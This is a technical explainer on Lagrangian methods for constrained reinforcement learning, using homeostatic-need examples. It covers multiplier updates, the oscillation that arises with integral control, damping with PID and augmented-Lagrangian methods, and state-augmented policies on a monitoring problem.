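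They also tested the theory in a grid world where the agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap shrank to practically zero when they computed the best policy for each value of the multiplier, and it shrank more slowly when they made only one small policy improvement per value. When they grouped squares and made the agent treat all squares in a group alike, the gap grew. With the coarsest grouping, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

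At the optimal multiplier λ*, the product λ*(J_C − d) equals zero. Either the agent uses the need's full budget or λ* is zero, which is called *complementary slackness*. If the upkeep robot had a budget of 5, it would stay within it without any upkeep, and λ* would be 0. A need that the agent meets without using its full budget therefore has no effect on the final policy.

*L3Ms* (2024), a paper on training language models under constraints, treats a constraint with a larger multiplier as more important. Needs can be compared this way only if their costs have comparable units. Measuring temperature in tenths of a degree instead of degrees makes the cost ten times larger and the multiplier ten times smaller, although the need is the same.

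### One training iteration

*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) is a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps by limiting how far each update can shift the probabilities of actions. PPO-Lagrangian adds a learned multiplier. For a coin collector with a budget of 25 per episode, one iteration could go as follows:

1. The collector follows its current policy for ten episodes, and the algorithm records each state, action, reward and deviation cost.
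2. The algorithm adds up the deviation cost of each episode and averages the ten totals. Suppose the average is 40.
3. It updates the multiplier. If λ was 1 and η is 0.02, the new value is 1 + 0.02 × (40 − 25) = 1.3.
4. It estimates two *advantages* for each recorded action. The reward advantage, A_r, is how much more return the action leads to than the policy's average in that state. The cost advantage, A_c, is the same comparison for deviation cost.
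5. It combines them into A = (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ).
6. PPO makes actions with a positive A more likely and actions with a negative A less likely.
7. The algorithm trains its two critics, one for reward and one for cost, on the new data.

Suppose that skipping a visit to the charging pad has a reward advantage of 3.5 and a cost advantage of 3. With the old λ of 1, A_r − λA_c is 0.5, so PPO would have made skipping more likely. Raising λ to 1.3 lowers the result to −0.4, so PPO now makes skipping less likely.

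Changing the multiplier λ can also change the ranking of several actions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a drone that provides network coverage can fly to a busy area, hover or go to its charger. The reward advantages of these actions are 5.2, 2.8 and 0.7, and their cost advantages, which measure network delay, are 1.4, 0.2 and −0.5. At λ = 4, the values of A_r − λA_c are −0.4, 2.0 and 2.7, which reverses the ranking by reward alone. By the same calculation, flying to the busy area ranks first when λ is below 2, hovering when it is between 2 and 3, and going to the charger when it is above 3.

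Dividing by 1 + λ keeps policy updates similar in size. Stooke and colleagues explain that without this division, a large λ can change the policy so much in one update that learning becomes unstable. The division does not change which policy is best for a given λ, but it reduces the weight on the task as λ rises, from 1/2 at λ = 1 to 1/100 at λ = 99.

The two critics are separate because λ keeps changing. Tessler and colleagues trained a single critic on r − λc, whose estimates become outdated whenever λ changes. Stooke and colleagues used separate critics for reward and cost, so a change in λ affects only how the algorithm combines their estimates.

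The cost estimate in step 2 should come from the current policy. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an algorithm that, unlike PPO, also learns from stored data collected by earlier policies. When the multipliers were updated very often using many of these old samples, they overshot significantly and did not settle. Waiting for fresh data before updating the multipliers gives better cost estimates, but it slows learning if the policy has to wait too.

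Implementation choices also affect what λ means. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes a standard version that updates λ with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step according to recent gradients. An excess of 40 may then raise λ by little more than an excess of 4 would. *PPO-EAL* (2026), a method for robot control, normalizes the reward and cost advantages before combining them. After such scaling, λ is no longer a number of coins per unit of deviation, though it still rises and falls with the violation.

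### Why the price should move slowly

The update rule moves λ toward λ* if the measured cost is that of the best policy for the current λ. Training the policy to convergence after every change to λ would satisfy this condition but take too long. PPO-Lagrangian instead improves the policy a little and then adjusts λ.

The convergence proofs for such methods require the multiplier λ to change more slowly than the policy. Tessler and colleagues let both learning rates shrink over time and require the ratio of the multiplier's rate to the policy's rate to approach zero. Rates of 1/k for the multiplier and 1/k^0.6 for the policy at update k meet their conditions. At update 10,000, the multiplier's rate is about 1/40 of the policy's. λ therefore stays nearly constant while the policy comes close to the best response to it.

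Even then, their proof guarantees only that training ends at a feasible policy, not necessarily the best one. It also assumes that the search for a lower cost never gets stuck at a policy that is over budget. This assumption could fail for a coin collector that has never found its charging pad. Every small detour uses energy without reaching the pad, so every small change to its policy may raise the cost.

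Many implementations keep the learning rates constant, which these proofs don't cover. Paternain and colleagues give a different guarantee for constant rates, which assumes that the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for each value of the multiplier. The number of updates needed is inversely proportional to η, but the remaining error can grow in proportion to η. Stooke and colleagues note that when the multiplier adjusts slowly, many policies may violate the limit during training before the penalty takes full effect.

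For a fixed policy, L is a straight line in λ. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the exact response is therefore "bang-bang": the best λ is zero when the policy is under budget and the highest allowed value when it is over. If we chose the best λ for the current policy instead of taking small steps, the upkeep robot would again alternate between no upkeep and nothing but upkeep.

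### Several needs

With several needs, each has its own cost, budget and multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σᵢ λᵢ(J_Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ)

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form with PPO. It multiplies each cost advantage by its own multiplier and subtracts the results from the reward advantage. After each policy update, it adjusts each multiplier according to the violation of the corresponding constraint. This adds only one number to learn per need, however large the policy network is.

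The needs still affect each other through the policy. Suppose the upkeep robot's motor also cools down during upkeep, with a heat cost of 3(1 − p) and a budget of 2.4. The heat budget requires only 20% upkeep, while the original budget requires 50%. If both multipliers start at 0 with η = 0.5, both needs are over budget, so the multipliers rise to 1 for the original need and 0.3 for heat. The robot then spends 24.5% of its time on upkeep, which is enough to meet the heat budget. The heat multiplier falls to 0.23, then 0.03, then 0, while the other continues toward 2.5. The heat multiplier's final value of 0 shows that the heat budget no longer limits the robot.

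*PPO-EAL* uses one learning rate for all its multipliers, but the same rate may not suit every need when the costs have different units. If the upkeep robot recorded its deviation in units ten times smaller, its cost and budget would be ten times larger. Each violation would then move λ ten times as far, and each unit of λ would have ten times as much effect on upkeep. The largest learning rate that avoids endless cycling would therefore fall from just under 2.5 to just under 0.025. Dividing each cost by its budget before training avoids this dependence on units, provided no budget is zero.

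### Budgets with no room to spare

Strict feasibility requires a single policy that meets every budget with some margin. A separate policy for each need is not enough. The size of the margin also limits how large the optimal Lagrange multiplier can be.

Suppose some policy earns J₀ and stays at least ξ below its budget. At price λ*, it has a Lagrangian value of at least J₀ + λ*ξ, and this can't exceed the best feasible return, J*. So

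λ* ≤ (J* − J₀)/ξ

For the upkeep robot, constant upkeep earns 0 and leaves a margin of 2, so λ* is at most 7.5/2 = 3.75. As the margin shrinks toward zero, this limit can grow without bound.

Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) use a bound of this kind in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* for agents that cannot observe their full state. Such an agent relies on a window of recent observations and actions, which makes its cost estimates less accurate. The researchers lower the budget to allow for this error, which uses up part of the margin, so the window must be long enough to keep the error well below the original margin.

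If the budget d is zero, J_C − d is never negative, because the deviation cost is never negative. The update rule can therefore raise λ but never lower it. If the upkeep robot has a budget of zero and η is 2, the first update takes λ from 0 to 8. The robot then does nothing but upkeep and has no further violations, so λ stays at 8, although 5 would have been enough. When cost estimates are noisy, one unlucky batch of episodes can raise λ permanently.

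A finite price can still exist without strict feasibility, as *A Simple Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty for Stochastic Optimization* (2014) notes. The upkeep robot's price of 5 is an example. But if the robot's return were 10√(1 − p), so that the first moments away from upkeep were worth the most, its best policy above λ = 1.25 would have a cost of 6.25/λ². This cost is positive at every price, so λ would rise forever.

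Sajedi-Hosseini, Fujisawa and colleagues (2026), in *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging*, describe this problem in a controller for electric-vehicle chargers. The controller follows a planned power level with a budget of zero for overloading the transformer that supplies the chargers. They note that the part of the multiplier that accumulates past violations can't decrease, and that its final value is not the return gained per unit of extra budget. In short training runs at a site with 20 charging ports, learning rates of 0.5, 2 and 8 gave final multipliers of 24, 54 and 146. Overload was close to zero in all three cases, so the final multiplier depended mostly on how the controller had learned.

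If no policy can meet the budget, λ keeps rising, and *Towards Constraint-aware Learning for Resource Allocation in NFV Networks* (2024) shows that it can grow without limit. The coin collector that starts with an energy of 20, below its band of 40 to 60, cannot meet a budget of zero. As λ grows, dividing by 1 + λ reduces the weight on coins almost to zero, and the collector stops learning its task.

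Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues saw a similar rise when they limited the controller to small corrections to an existing charging rule. The multiplier reached 342 and was still climbing toward its cap of 500, while overload stayed at about 1.07 kilowatt-hours per day, compared with 0.003 without the restriction. A multiplier that keeps rising while the constrained quantity hardly falls suggests that no policy the agent can learn will meet the budget.

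A small positive budget lets λ fall again, but a larger one can worsen performance. When Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues allowed 0.5 kilowatt-hours of overload per day in training, λ repeatedly fell to zero, and the error in following the planned power level fell from 123.6 to 114.0 kilowatt-hours per day. With a budget of 2 kilowatt-hours per day, the error rose to 135.6, and drivers' average satisfaction, measured by how full their batteries were at departure, fell from 0.970 to 0.945.

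## Why the multiplier oscillates and how to damp it

In the upkeep example, λ rose smoothly to 2.5 because the robot immediately adopted the best policy for each new λ. In practice, a policy needs many small steps to respond. While it catches up, λ keeps changing, and both can overshoot repeatedly.

### The standard update is integral control

Apart from clipping at zero, the update λ ← λ + η(J_C − d) sets λ to its starting value plus η times the sum of all violations so far. Engineers call this *integral control*. λ rises for as long as the cost exceeds the budget, so it peaks when the violation ends, after the violation was at its worst.

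Suppose the upkeep robot adjusts its policy gradually, adding 0.01 × (−20p + 4λ) to its share of upkeep p at each update. With η at 0.5, as before, training goes as follows:

| Updates | λ | Share of upkeep | Cost (budget 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 4.00 |
| 4 | 3.70 | 21% | 3.17 |
| 7 | 4.81 | 52% | 1.91 |
| 11 | 3.73 | 75% | 1.01 |
| 18 | 1.35 | 49% | 2.05 |
| 22 | 1.89 | 38% | 2.49 |

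At update 7 the cost is back within the budget, but λ is almost twice its correct value. The robot therefore keeps adding upkeep until upkeep takes three quarters of its time and the cost is only half the budget. λ then falls until the cost exceeds the budget again at update 18, and the cost keeps rising for a few more updates. Each swing is smaller than the last, but the robot alternates between neglecting its task and its need.

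### A spring with too little friction

Platt and Barr analyzed this behavior in *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1988). They considered a system that minimizes f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. In their method, x moves downhill on f + λg, while λ changes at the rate ηg. As Stooke and colleagues restate it, combining the two rules gives

x″ + A x′ + η g(x)∇g(x) = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

x′ is the speed at which x changes during training, x″ is its acceleration, ∇g is the slope of g, and ∇² stands for curvature. The same equation describes a weight on a spring. The last term pulls x toward the point where the constraint holds, and A acts as friction. Platt and Barr showed that x converges to a solution that satisfies the constraint if A is positive definite, meaning there is friction in every direction. They also noted that x tends to oscillate on the way.

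For the upkeep robot, let a be the rate at which the policy moves. Then p′ = a(−20p + 4λ) and λ′ = η(2 − 4p). Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

p″ + 20a p′ + 16aη p = 8aη

A system like this oscillates when the square of the friction coefficient is less than four times the spring coefficient. Here that means 400a² < 64aη, or η > 6.25a. In the table, a is 0.01, so the threshold is 0.0625, and η is 0.5, eight times that.

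The friction term 20a comes entirely from the curvature of the task return, 10(1 − p²). The coin collector's choice between two routes, where the best policy has to randomize, has no such curvature. If the collector takes the rich route with probability q, its return is 4 + 6q and its cost is 2 + 6q, both linear in q. The equation becomes q″ + 36aη q = 18aη, which has no friction term, so q and λ circle their correct values forever.

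Training in separate steps makes the oscillation worse. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) derives a stability condition for this kind of training. For the upkeep robot, η must be below 1.25, half the limit for a robot that always adopts the best policy immediately. Above 1.25, the swings grow until λ reaches zero or the robot runs out of time to reallocate, even if the policy changes very slowly.

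Baelde also looked up the default learning rates in three widely used code libraries. The multiplier's rate is up to 167 times the policy's in OpenAI's library and up to 117 times in the other two, one of which is OmniSafe. The upkeep robot starts to oscillate at a ratio of 6.25. The convergence proofs described earlier require the multiplier to learn more slowly than the policy, but practitioners avoid this because it prolongs violations.

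### Adding a proportional and a derivative term

Stooke and colleagues proposed to set λ with a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = K_P × (current violation) + K_I × (sum of violations) + K_D × (recent rise in cost)

Negative results become zero. K_I has the same role as η, and setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the standard update.

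If β is the proportional gain, K_P, the upkeep equation becomes

p″ + (20a + 16aβ)p′ + 16aη p = 8aη

The new term damps the oscillation and leaves the resting point at 50% upkeep. With β = 1, the threshold for oscillation rises from 6.25a to 20.25a. At the rates in the table, stopping the oscillation completely takes a β of about 2.3, but β = 1 removes most of it. λ peaks at 3.59 instead of 4.81, and the cost falls to 1.69 and climbs back to 2.04, instead of falling to 1.01 and climbing back to 2.49. The proportional part shrinks along with the violation, so λ starts to fall before the cost reaches the budget.

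The controller still needs its integral term, because λ has to stay at 2.5 even when the violation, and therefore the proportional term, is zero. With β = 1 and no integral term, the robot's cost would settle at 3.11, well over budget.

The derivative term is harder to justify from the equation. With a gain of γ, it changes p″ to (1 + 16aγ)p″, which adds inertia instead of friction. This slows the swings but lowers the threshold for oscillation. Stooke and colleagues warn that the term acts predictively but may cause instability. Their experiments use a more cautious version, which responds only when the cost is rising and compares smoothed costs 15 iterations apart.

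### The founding experiment

Stooke and colleagues tested their controller with PPO in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots earn reward for reaching goals or pressing buttons and incur a cost for touching hazards. With the standard update, they saw oscillation or slow recovery from overshoot in most environments. In one task, a four-legged robot had to press buttons under a cost limit of 200 per episode. Its cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter cycle behind the cost. This lag is typical of badly tuned integral control and matches the table above, where λ is highest or lowest as the cost crosses the budget.

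They then varied K_I over several orders of magnitude in four tasks, with three different robots and cost limits from 25 to 200. With integral control alone, raising K_I made the oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared. The spring equation predicts the shorter period but not the smaller swings, because a higher η makes the upkeep robot overshoot more. The swings may shrink because the cost in these tasks keeps rising as the robot gets better at collecting reward. Unlike the upkeep robot's correct λ, which is constant, the correct λ in these tasks would then rise throughout training, and a λ that adjusts faster would stay closer to it.

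A fast multiplier lowered the return. In the button task, K_I = 0.1 removed the oscillation in cost, but the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), jumped between its extremes during the first 500 iterations. The policy learns little about its task while that weight is close to 1. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady and the return stayed high.

Proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 reduced most of the oscillation to the level of the noise whenever K_I was above 0.0001, and returns remained relatively high as long as K_I was below 0.1. Stooke and colleagues also totaled the violations over each training run. A proportional term lowered this total in all four tasks for any K_I below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. Some combinations of the two gains gave a high return with few violations, which no value of K_I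 achieved alone. Each result is an average of only four runs, but the pattern was consistent across the tasks.

The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the button task, with or without the proportional term, and slowed the rise in cost toward the limit. In another test, where the cost limit rose from 10 to 35 partway through training, the derivative term made the cost climb to the new limit more gradually and with less overshoot. An agent whose tolerance band widens during training would face a similar change in its limit.

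The scale of the rewards affects damping as well as the size of λ. If the upkeep robot's task rewards were ten times as large, the friction term would be 200a and the threshold for oscillation would rise from 6.25a to 625a. Gains that work well on one task can therefore make λ oscillate on another with smaller rewards. The researchers' final test examined reward scale in a goal-reaching task with K_I = 0.001 and K_P = 0.1, where multiplying the rewards by ten had the same effect as dividing the gains by ten. The gradient weighting described earlier removed almost all of this difference. A weight based on how far reward and cost each shift the policy's action probabilities worked less well.

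Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, tried PID control with a different learning algorithm and still saw oscillation. They point out that the sum of violations grows very quickly when the limit is tight and the first policies are unsafe. Engineers call this *wind-up*, and it leaves λ far too high by the time the policy improves. They replace the sum with a weighted average that gives older violations less weight. By their formula, however, this average fades to zero once violations stop, so it can't keep λ positive unless some violation remains.

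### Augmented Lagrangians

An older remedy, the *augmented Lagrangian*, changes the objective instead of the multiplier's update. It subtracts an extra penalty of (ρ/2)(J_C − d)², where ρ is a constant. In the upkeep example this adds 16aρ to the friction, the same amount as a proportional gain of ρ would. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, describe the same effect for policies that generate actions with a diffusion model, where the penalty adds curvature near the edge of the constraint without changing the optimal policy. The optimum doesn't change because the penalty and its slope are both zero when the cost equals the budget.

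The two methods match beyond this example. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, proved that updating λ with proportional and integral terms is equivalent to running ordinary gradient steps on the augmented Lagrangian. The proportional-integral rule had worked well in practice but lacked formal guarantees. Because of the equivalence, the older method's guarantees also apply to it, including convergence to every local solution, with the error shrinking by a constant factor per step.

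*SPPID* (2026) calls the original PID rule heuristic and notes that researchers have analyzed such controllers for equality and inequality constraints separately, but not for both at once. An agent with needs could have both, such as a limit on deviation during a trip (an inequality) and a requirement that the battery end the trip at exactly its starting charge (an equality).

The penalty method also has two disadvantages. Stooke and colleagues point out that if the cost is a curved function of the policy's parameters, the penalty adds a second curvature term that can reduce the friction. Baelde notes that in the classical version, ρ is also the multiplier's learning rate, so a designer can't add friction without making λ change faster. For the upkeep robot with η = 0.5, the classical version raises the friction only from 0.2 to 0.28, and the oscillation continues.

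### Adjusting the correction to the slope

A fixed proportional gain adds friction in proportion to the square of the constraint's slope. The upkeep robot's cost falls by 4 per unit of upkeep, so β is multiplied by 16. If the slope were 0.5, the same gain would add 1/64 as much friction.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) corrects for this by adding κ(J_C − d)/‖∇g‖² to λ whenever the cost exceeds the budget, where κ is a constant between 0 and 1 and ‖∇g‖ is the current slope. The correction is stronger where the cost responds more weakly to the policy. In a linear example, it adds the same friction, κa, for any slope. This is at most a for the upkeep robot, which already has 20a, so the benefit there would be small. The correction would help more for a robot with little friction of its own.

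The researchers compared this method with others on nine simulated tasks, all with a cost limit of 25. Five of them show how much the results vary. Each cell gives the return at the end of training, with the cost in parentheses:

| Task | Standard update | PID | Augmented Lagrangian | Slope-adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 2,961 (24.5) | 3,232 (24.5) |
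| HalfCheetah | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 1,771 (23.1) | 2,008 (15.5) |
| Hopper | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,230 (23.6) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| CarGoal | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 26.0 (25.0) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| PointGoal | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 23.1 (24.3) | 23.8 (23.7) |

The slope-adjusted method stayed within the limit on all five tasks and usually had the highest return among the methods that did. PID control was the best of the four methods on HalfCheetah but lost most of the return on the two navigation tasks, so it is not a reliable default. The augmented Lagrangian affected the consistency of the cost across runs more than it affected the return. On HalfCheetah, the 95% confidence interval for its cost over five runs was ±0.5, compared with ±3.6 for the standard update.

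Averages from the end of training are a poor measure of oscillation, so Belouadah and colleagues also measured how long a policy took to get back under the limit after a violation. On three of the walking and running tasks, their method took 2.3 to 4.2 epochs where the slope was shallow and 5.3 to 7.5 where it was steep, with almost no loss of reward in either case. Recovery is deliberately slower on steep slopes because a strong correction there could overshoot. The method relies on a good estimate of the slope, and Belouadah and colleagues expect it to do worse when costs are rare or change abruptly. A car that only has to be charged by its departure time has a cost of this kind.

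### Disturbance rejection

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses another technique from engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It differs from PID control in two ways.

First, the budget starts at the current cost and tightens gradually to its final value. Suppose the cost starts at 100 and isn't yet changing, the final budget is 25, and the tightening rate is 0.1 per update. The temporary budget is then about 80 after 10 updates and 28 after 50. The gradual tightening reduces wind-up by keeping λ from accumulating a large sum of early violations.

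Second, the controller estimates how much of the change in cost comes from something other than λ, such as noise or the policy's own learning, and adjusts λ to cancel it. Combining this estimate with the other terms gives a PID controller that follows the temporary budget. Its three gains all depend on a single number, which the algorithm sets from the cost changes it observes during training. The proof that the cost stays close to the temporary budget applies only to a simplified model of training.

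They trained PPO on several tasks with a cost limit of 25 and counted how many training episodes exceeded it:

| Task | Standard update | PID | Disturbance rejection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CarButton | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% |
| CarCircle | 46.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% |
| RacecarGoal | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% |
| RacecarPush | 57.9% | 70.8% | 47.3% |

The improvement is large, although results varied widely between the five runs, with standard deviations of 13 to 25 percentage points. PID control was worse than the standard update on two of the four tasks. Both new parts seem to help. In a separate test on RacecarGoal, the full method exceeded the limit in 33% of episodes, compared with 65% without the gradual budget and 54% without the adaptive gain.

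The method still needs tuning despite the adaptive gain. On the same task, changing one of the remaining gains from 0.01 to 1 raised the share of violations from 20% to 70%. Some of the improvement also comes from making the agent more cautious, so it gives up reward that the constraint allows. When Zhang and colleagues trained a hopping robot with another algorithm, TRPO, disturbance rejection cut the average cost from 24.4 to 12.0, half of the agent's budget, but the reward fell from 1,448 to 1,081.

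### Needs that change over the day

Some movement of λ is correct, because the right value changes with the need and the budget. A house needs more heating at night, so the correct λ for warmth rises and falls each day. If the upkeep robot's budget varied slowly between 1.8 and 2.2, its correct λ would vary between 2.75 and 2.25, and tuning the learning rates should not remove that variation.

Baelde calculated how much the learning process adds to the swing in λ. It adds nothing when the cycle is slow. At the worst frequency, the swing grows in proportion to the ratio of the multiplier's learning rate to the policy's, once that ratio exceeds a threshold. The threshold for the upkeep robot is 25, so at OmniSafe's default ratio of 117, λ could swing almost five times as far as it should.

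A second effect occurs when the *benefit* of upkeep varies, as it does for a robot that charges from a solar panel. In most implementations, the policy update estimates this benefit with a learned critic, which lags behind changes in the environment, while the multiplier update uses the cost the agent has just incurred. The variation would not cause instability if both updates reflected the same benefit at every moment, but a large enough mismatch can amplify the oscillation when the environment completes two cycles in each natural period of λ.

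Baelde saw this pattern in a simulated agent trained with soft actor-critic. When the learning-rate ratio was 100 and the benefit varied strongly, λ locked into it in 29 of 50 runs. PID control reduced this to 2 of 50, although most of the loss in return remained. Using the critic's estimate for both updates also suppressed the pattern and halved the loss in return, but any bias in the critic then becomes a lasting error in the cost. The pattern matters mainly for agents that keep learning while they operate. If every training batch covers whole days, the daily variation largely averages out.

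### Slow needs and competing needs

Homeostatic needs differ from the hazards in these experiments in two ways that probably make oscillation worse. No published study appears to have measured either effect for energy or temperature, so most of what follows is inference from the equations.

A robot that touches a hazard incurs a cost immediately, but one that stops charging may not incur a cost for a long time. Suppose a battery lasts 5,000 steps, the policy changes every 500 steps, and the battery keeps its charge between updates. A policy that neglects charging can then incur no cost for several updates, while λ falls. When the battery leaves its band, λ has to climb back up. Even after the policy starts charging again, the battery takes time to refill, and λ keeps rising because of violations the current policy didn't cause.

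The oscillation in the table still dies out if the upkeep robot's cost measurements are one update old, but it grows by about a fifth per cycle if they are two updates old. A proportional gain of 1 extends the tolerable delay to three updates, and lowering η from 0.5 to 0.1 extends it to 15. But with the lower η, violations must add up to 25 instead of 5 before λ reaches its correct value.

Resetting the battery at the start of each episode avoids the problem if one policy controls the whole episode. Even the founding experiment didn't meet this condition. Stooke and colleagues updated the policy after every 128 steps of each simulation, while episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so about eight successive policies contributed to each measured cost. The delay affects only λ. The policy observes the battery level directly and can respond to a low charge at once if it has learned to.

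The other difference is that needs compete for time. Suppose the robot spends a share p₁ of its time charging and p₂ cooling down, and its task return is 10(1 − (p₁ + p₂)²). Each need has a cost of 4(1 − pᵢ) and a budget of 3, so the robot should spend a quarter of its time on each. Moving time from charging to cooling leaves the total unchanged, and therefore also the task return. The return has no curvature in that direction and provides no friction. If s is the difference p₁ − p₂, the equation is

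s″ + 16aη s = 0

The robot can therefore alternate indefinitely between too much charging and too much cooling, even though its total upkeep settles. Adding a proportional gain of β on each need stops the alternation by adding damping of 16aβ. Diminishing returns from upkeep would also help, because they would make the cost curved.

Needs that depend on the same activity also interact. In the earlier example where upkeep also cooled the motor, both multipliers push the robot toward upkeep while both needs are over budget. The spring coefficient rises from 16aη to 25aη, and the threshold for oscillation falls from 6.25a to 4a, so a learning rate that works for either need alone may be too high for the two together.

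*LOCU* (2026) provides the closest measurement, from tests of PID control with several safety constraints on one policy. The costs stayed reasonably stable near their limits only in a narrow range of gains, for example at K_I = 0.001. Each curve averages over many settings of the other two gains, so a few bad combinations could account for some of the instability. Still, the wide range of workable gains that Stooke and colleagues found with a single constraint may not carry over to an agent with several needs.

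## Bounds that hold on average but not for the final policy

A proportional term can damp the swings of a policy that changes in small steps. But in some problems the best policy jumps from one extreme to another as λ changes, so λ would keep moving even if the agent always switched to the best policy immediately.

This happens when the best policy has to be randomized, as in the coin collector's choice between two routes. For any fixed λ, at least one best policy is deterministic, so even at λ* the randomized policy can only tie with a deterministic one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be common, since CMDPs often have randomized solutions.

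### The monitoring problem

Their example has three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0, the agent must go to R1 or R2. From R1 or R2, it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of R1 and R2, and otherwise be at R0 as much as possible. For an agent with needs, R0 could hold the coins, R1 a charging pad and R2 a cooling station. Each requirement is a cost of 1 for every step spent away from the required place, and the average cost per step must be at most 2/3.

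The agent can spend at most a third of its time in R0 while meeting both requirements. It reaches this limit by choosing each of its two available moves with probability 1/2 at every step. A deterministic policy can't meet both requirements, because it always leaves R0 in the same direction.

With multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, a step is worth 1 at R0, λ₁ at R1 and λ₂ at R2, apart from a constant. The best policy depends on the multipliers as follows:

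- If both are below 1, the agent returns to R0 every second step. That leaves half its time for R1 and R2, which together need two thirds.
- If the larger one is above 1, the agent stays at that place forever and never visits the other.
- If both equal 1, every step is worth the same, so every policy is a best policy.

At the correct multipliers, λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the policy that meets both requirements ties for best with one that never cools down, so the multipliers don't help the agent choose between them. Fixed weights on needs can therefore fail even when they are correct, not only when the right values are unknown.

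An agent with a memory could meet both requirements without randomizing. It could repeat the cycle R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2, spending a third of its time in each place and never more than four steps in a row away from its charger. Under the random policy, absences also average four steps but have no upper limit. An ordinary policy can't follow the cycle because it chooses actions from the current state alone, and the cycle leaves R0 in different directions on different visits.

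### What the long-run guarantee covers

A changing λ can serve as this memory. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues considered an agent that follows a best policy for the current λ for T₀ steps (an *epoch*), updates λ by the measured shortfall, and continues this way forever. They proved that each requirement then holds for the long-run average with probability 1, and that the expected long-run task reward is at most ηB²/2 below the best feasible value. The theorem has three assumptions:

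- Some policy meets every requirement with room to spare.
- The reward for a requirement never differs from its required level by more than B in a single step.
- The average over an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average.

This guarantee applies to every infinite run, except for a set with probability zero. In this way it is stronger than an ordinary budget, which limits the average cost over many runs.

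The last assumption is doubtful for needs that change slowly. If an epoch starts with a full battery, a policy that never charges can look harmless until the epoch ends. A second version of the theorem allows biased estimates if the epochs are long enough and the dual function D(λ) rises fast enough away from its minimum, but its guarantee permits a further loss of return.

Neither version guarantees anything about a single policy. In the monitoring problem, a deterministic best policy for any λ fails at least one requirement, so a designer who stops the process and keeps the current policy gets an agent that neglects a need. The theorem also doesn't limit how long a shortfall may last. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) shows that a related method's total violation over T steps grows no faster than about √T, so its average violation per step shrinks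 at least about as fast as 1/√T.

### Feeding the multiplier to the policy

To apply the theorem, an agent needs an optimal policy for each value that λ takes. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train one policy that takes λ as an input, in a method called *state augmentation*. During training, the algorithm samples many combinations of state and λ and rewards the policy according to the sampled λ. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used to train the policy. After training, the policy's weights stay fixed. The agent starts with λ = 0, follows the policy for an epoch, updates λ and repeats, so its behavior changes as λ does.

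In their first experiment, on the monitoring problem, epochs lasted ten steps and η was 0.5. With these settings, the multiplier for a place rises by 0.17 in an epoch without visits. It falls by 0.08 if the agent spends half the epoch there and by 0.33 if it spends the whole epoch there. If we ignore the steps lost in moving between places, the agent can settle into this cycle:

| Epoch | λ₁ | λ₂ | Time at R0 | Time at R1 | Time at R2 |
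| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 1.03 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 1.04 | 0.69 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

After the sixth epoch, both multipliers are back at their starting values. No epoch meets both requirements, but over the whole cycle the agent spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

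The experiment ran for 1,000 epochs and showed the same kind of switching. In epoch 989, λ₁ rose above 1 and the probability of staying at R1 jumped from 0 to 1. Over the whole run, the agent spent an average of one third of its time at R1.

An ordinary primal-dual method also met the requirements on average, but it reacted much more slowly because it had to relearn its policy after each switch. Over 400,000 epochs with a smaller η of 0.0025, λ₁ passed 1 at about epoch 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until about epoch 390,000. An agent that stays away from its charger for those 8,000 epochs, at ten steps each, falls about 27,000 steps behind.

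In the second experiment, an agent moved around a 10-by-10 square and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. The researchers trained the policy for a million iterations, then ran it 100 times for 200,000 steps each, updating λ at every step with η = 0.01. All 100 runs met all four requirements, usually by a margin. But the test was fairly easy, because the requirements took up only half of the agent's time and no task reward competed with them.

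### How λ resembles hunger

If λ starts at zero and the update never has to clip it, its value in the monitoring problem is

λ = (η/T₀) × (steps required at the place so far − steps spent there)

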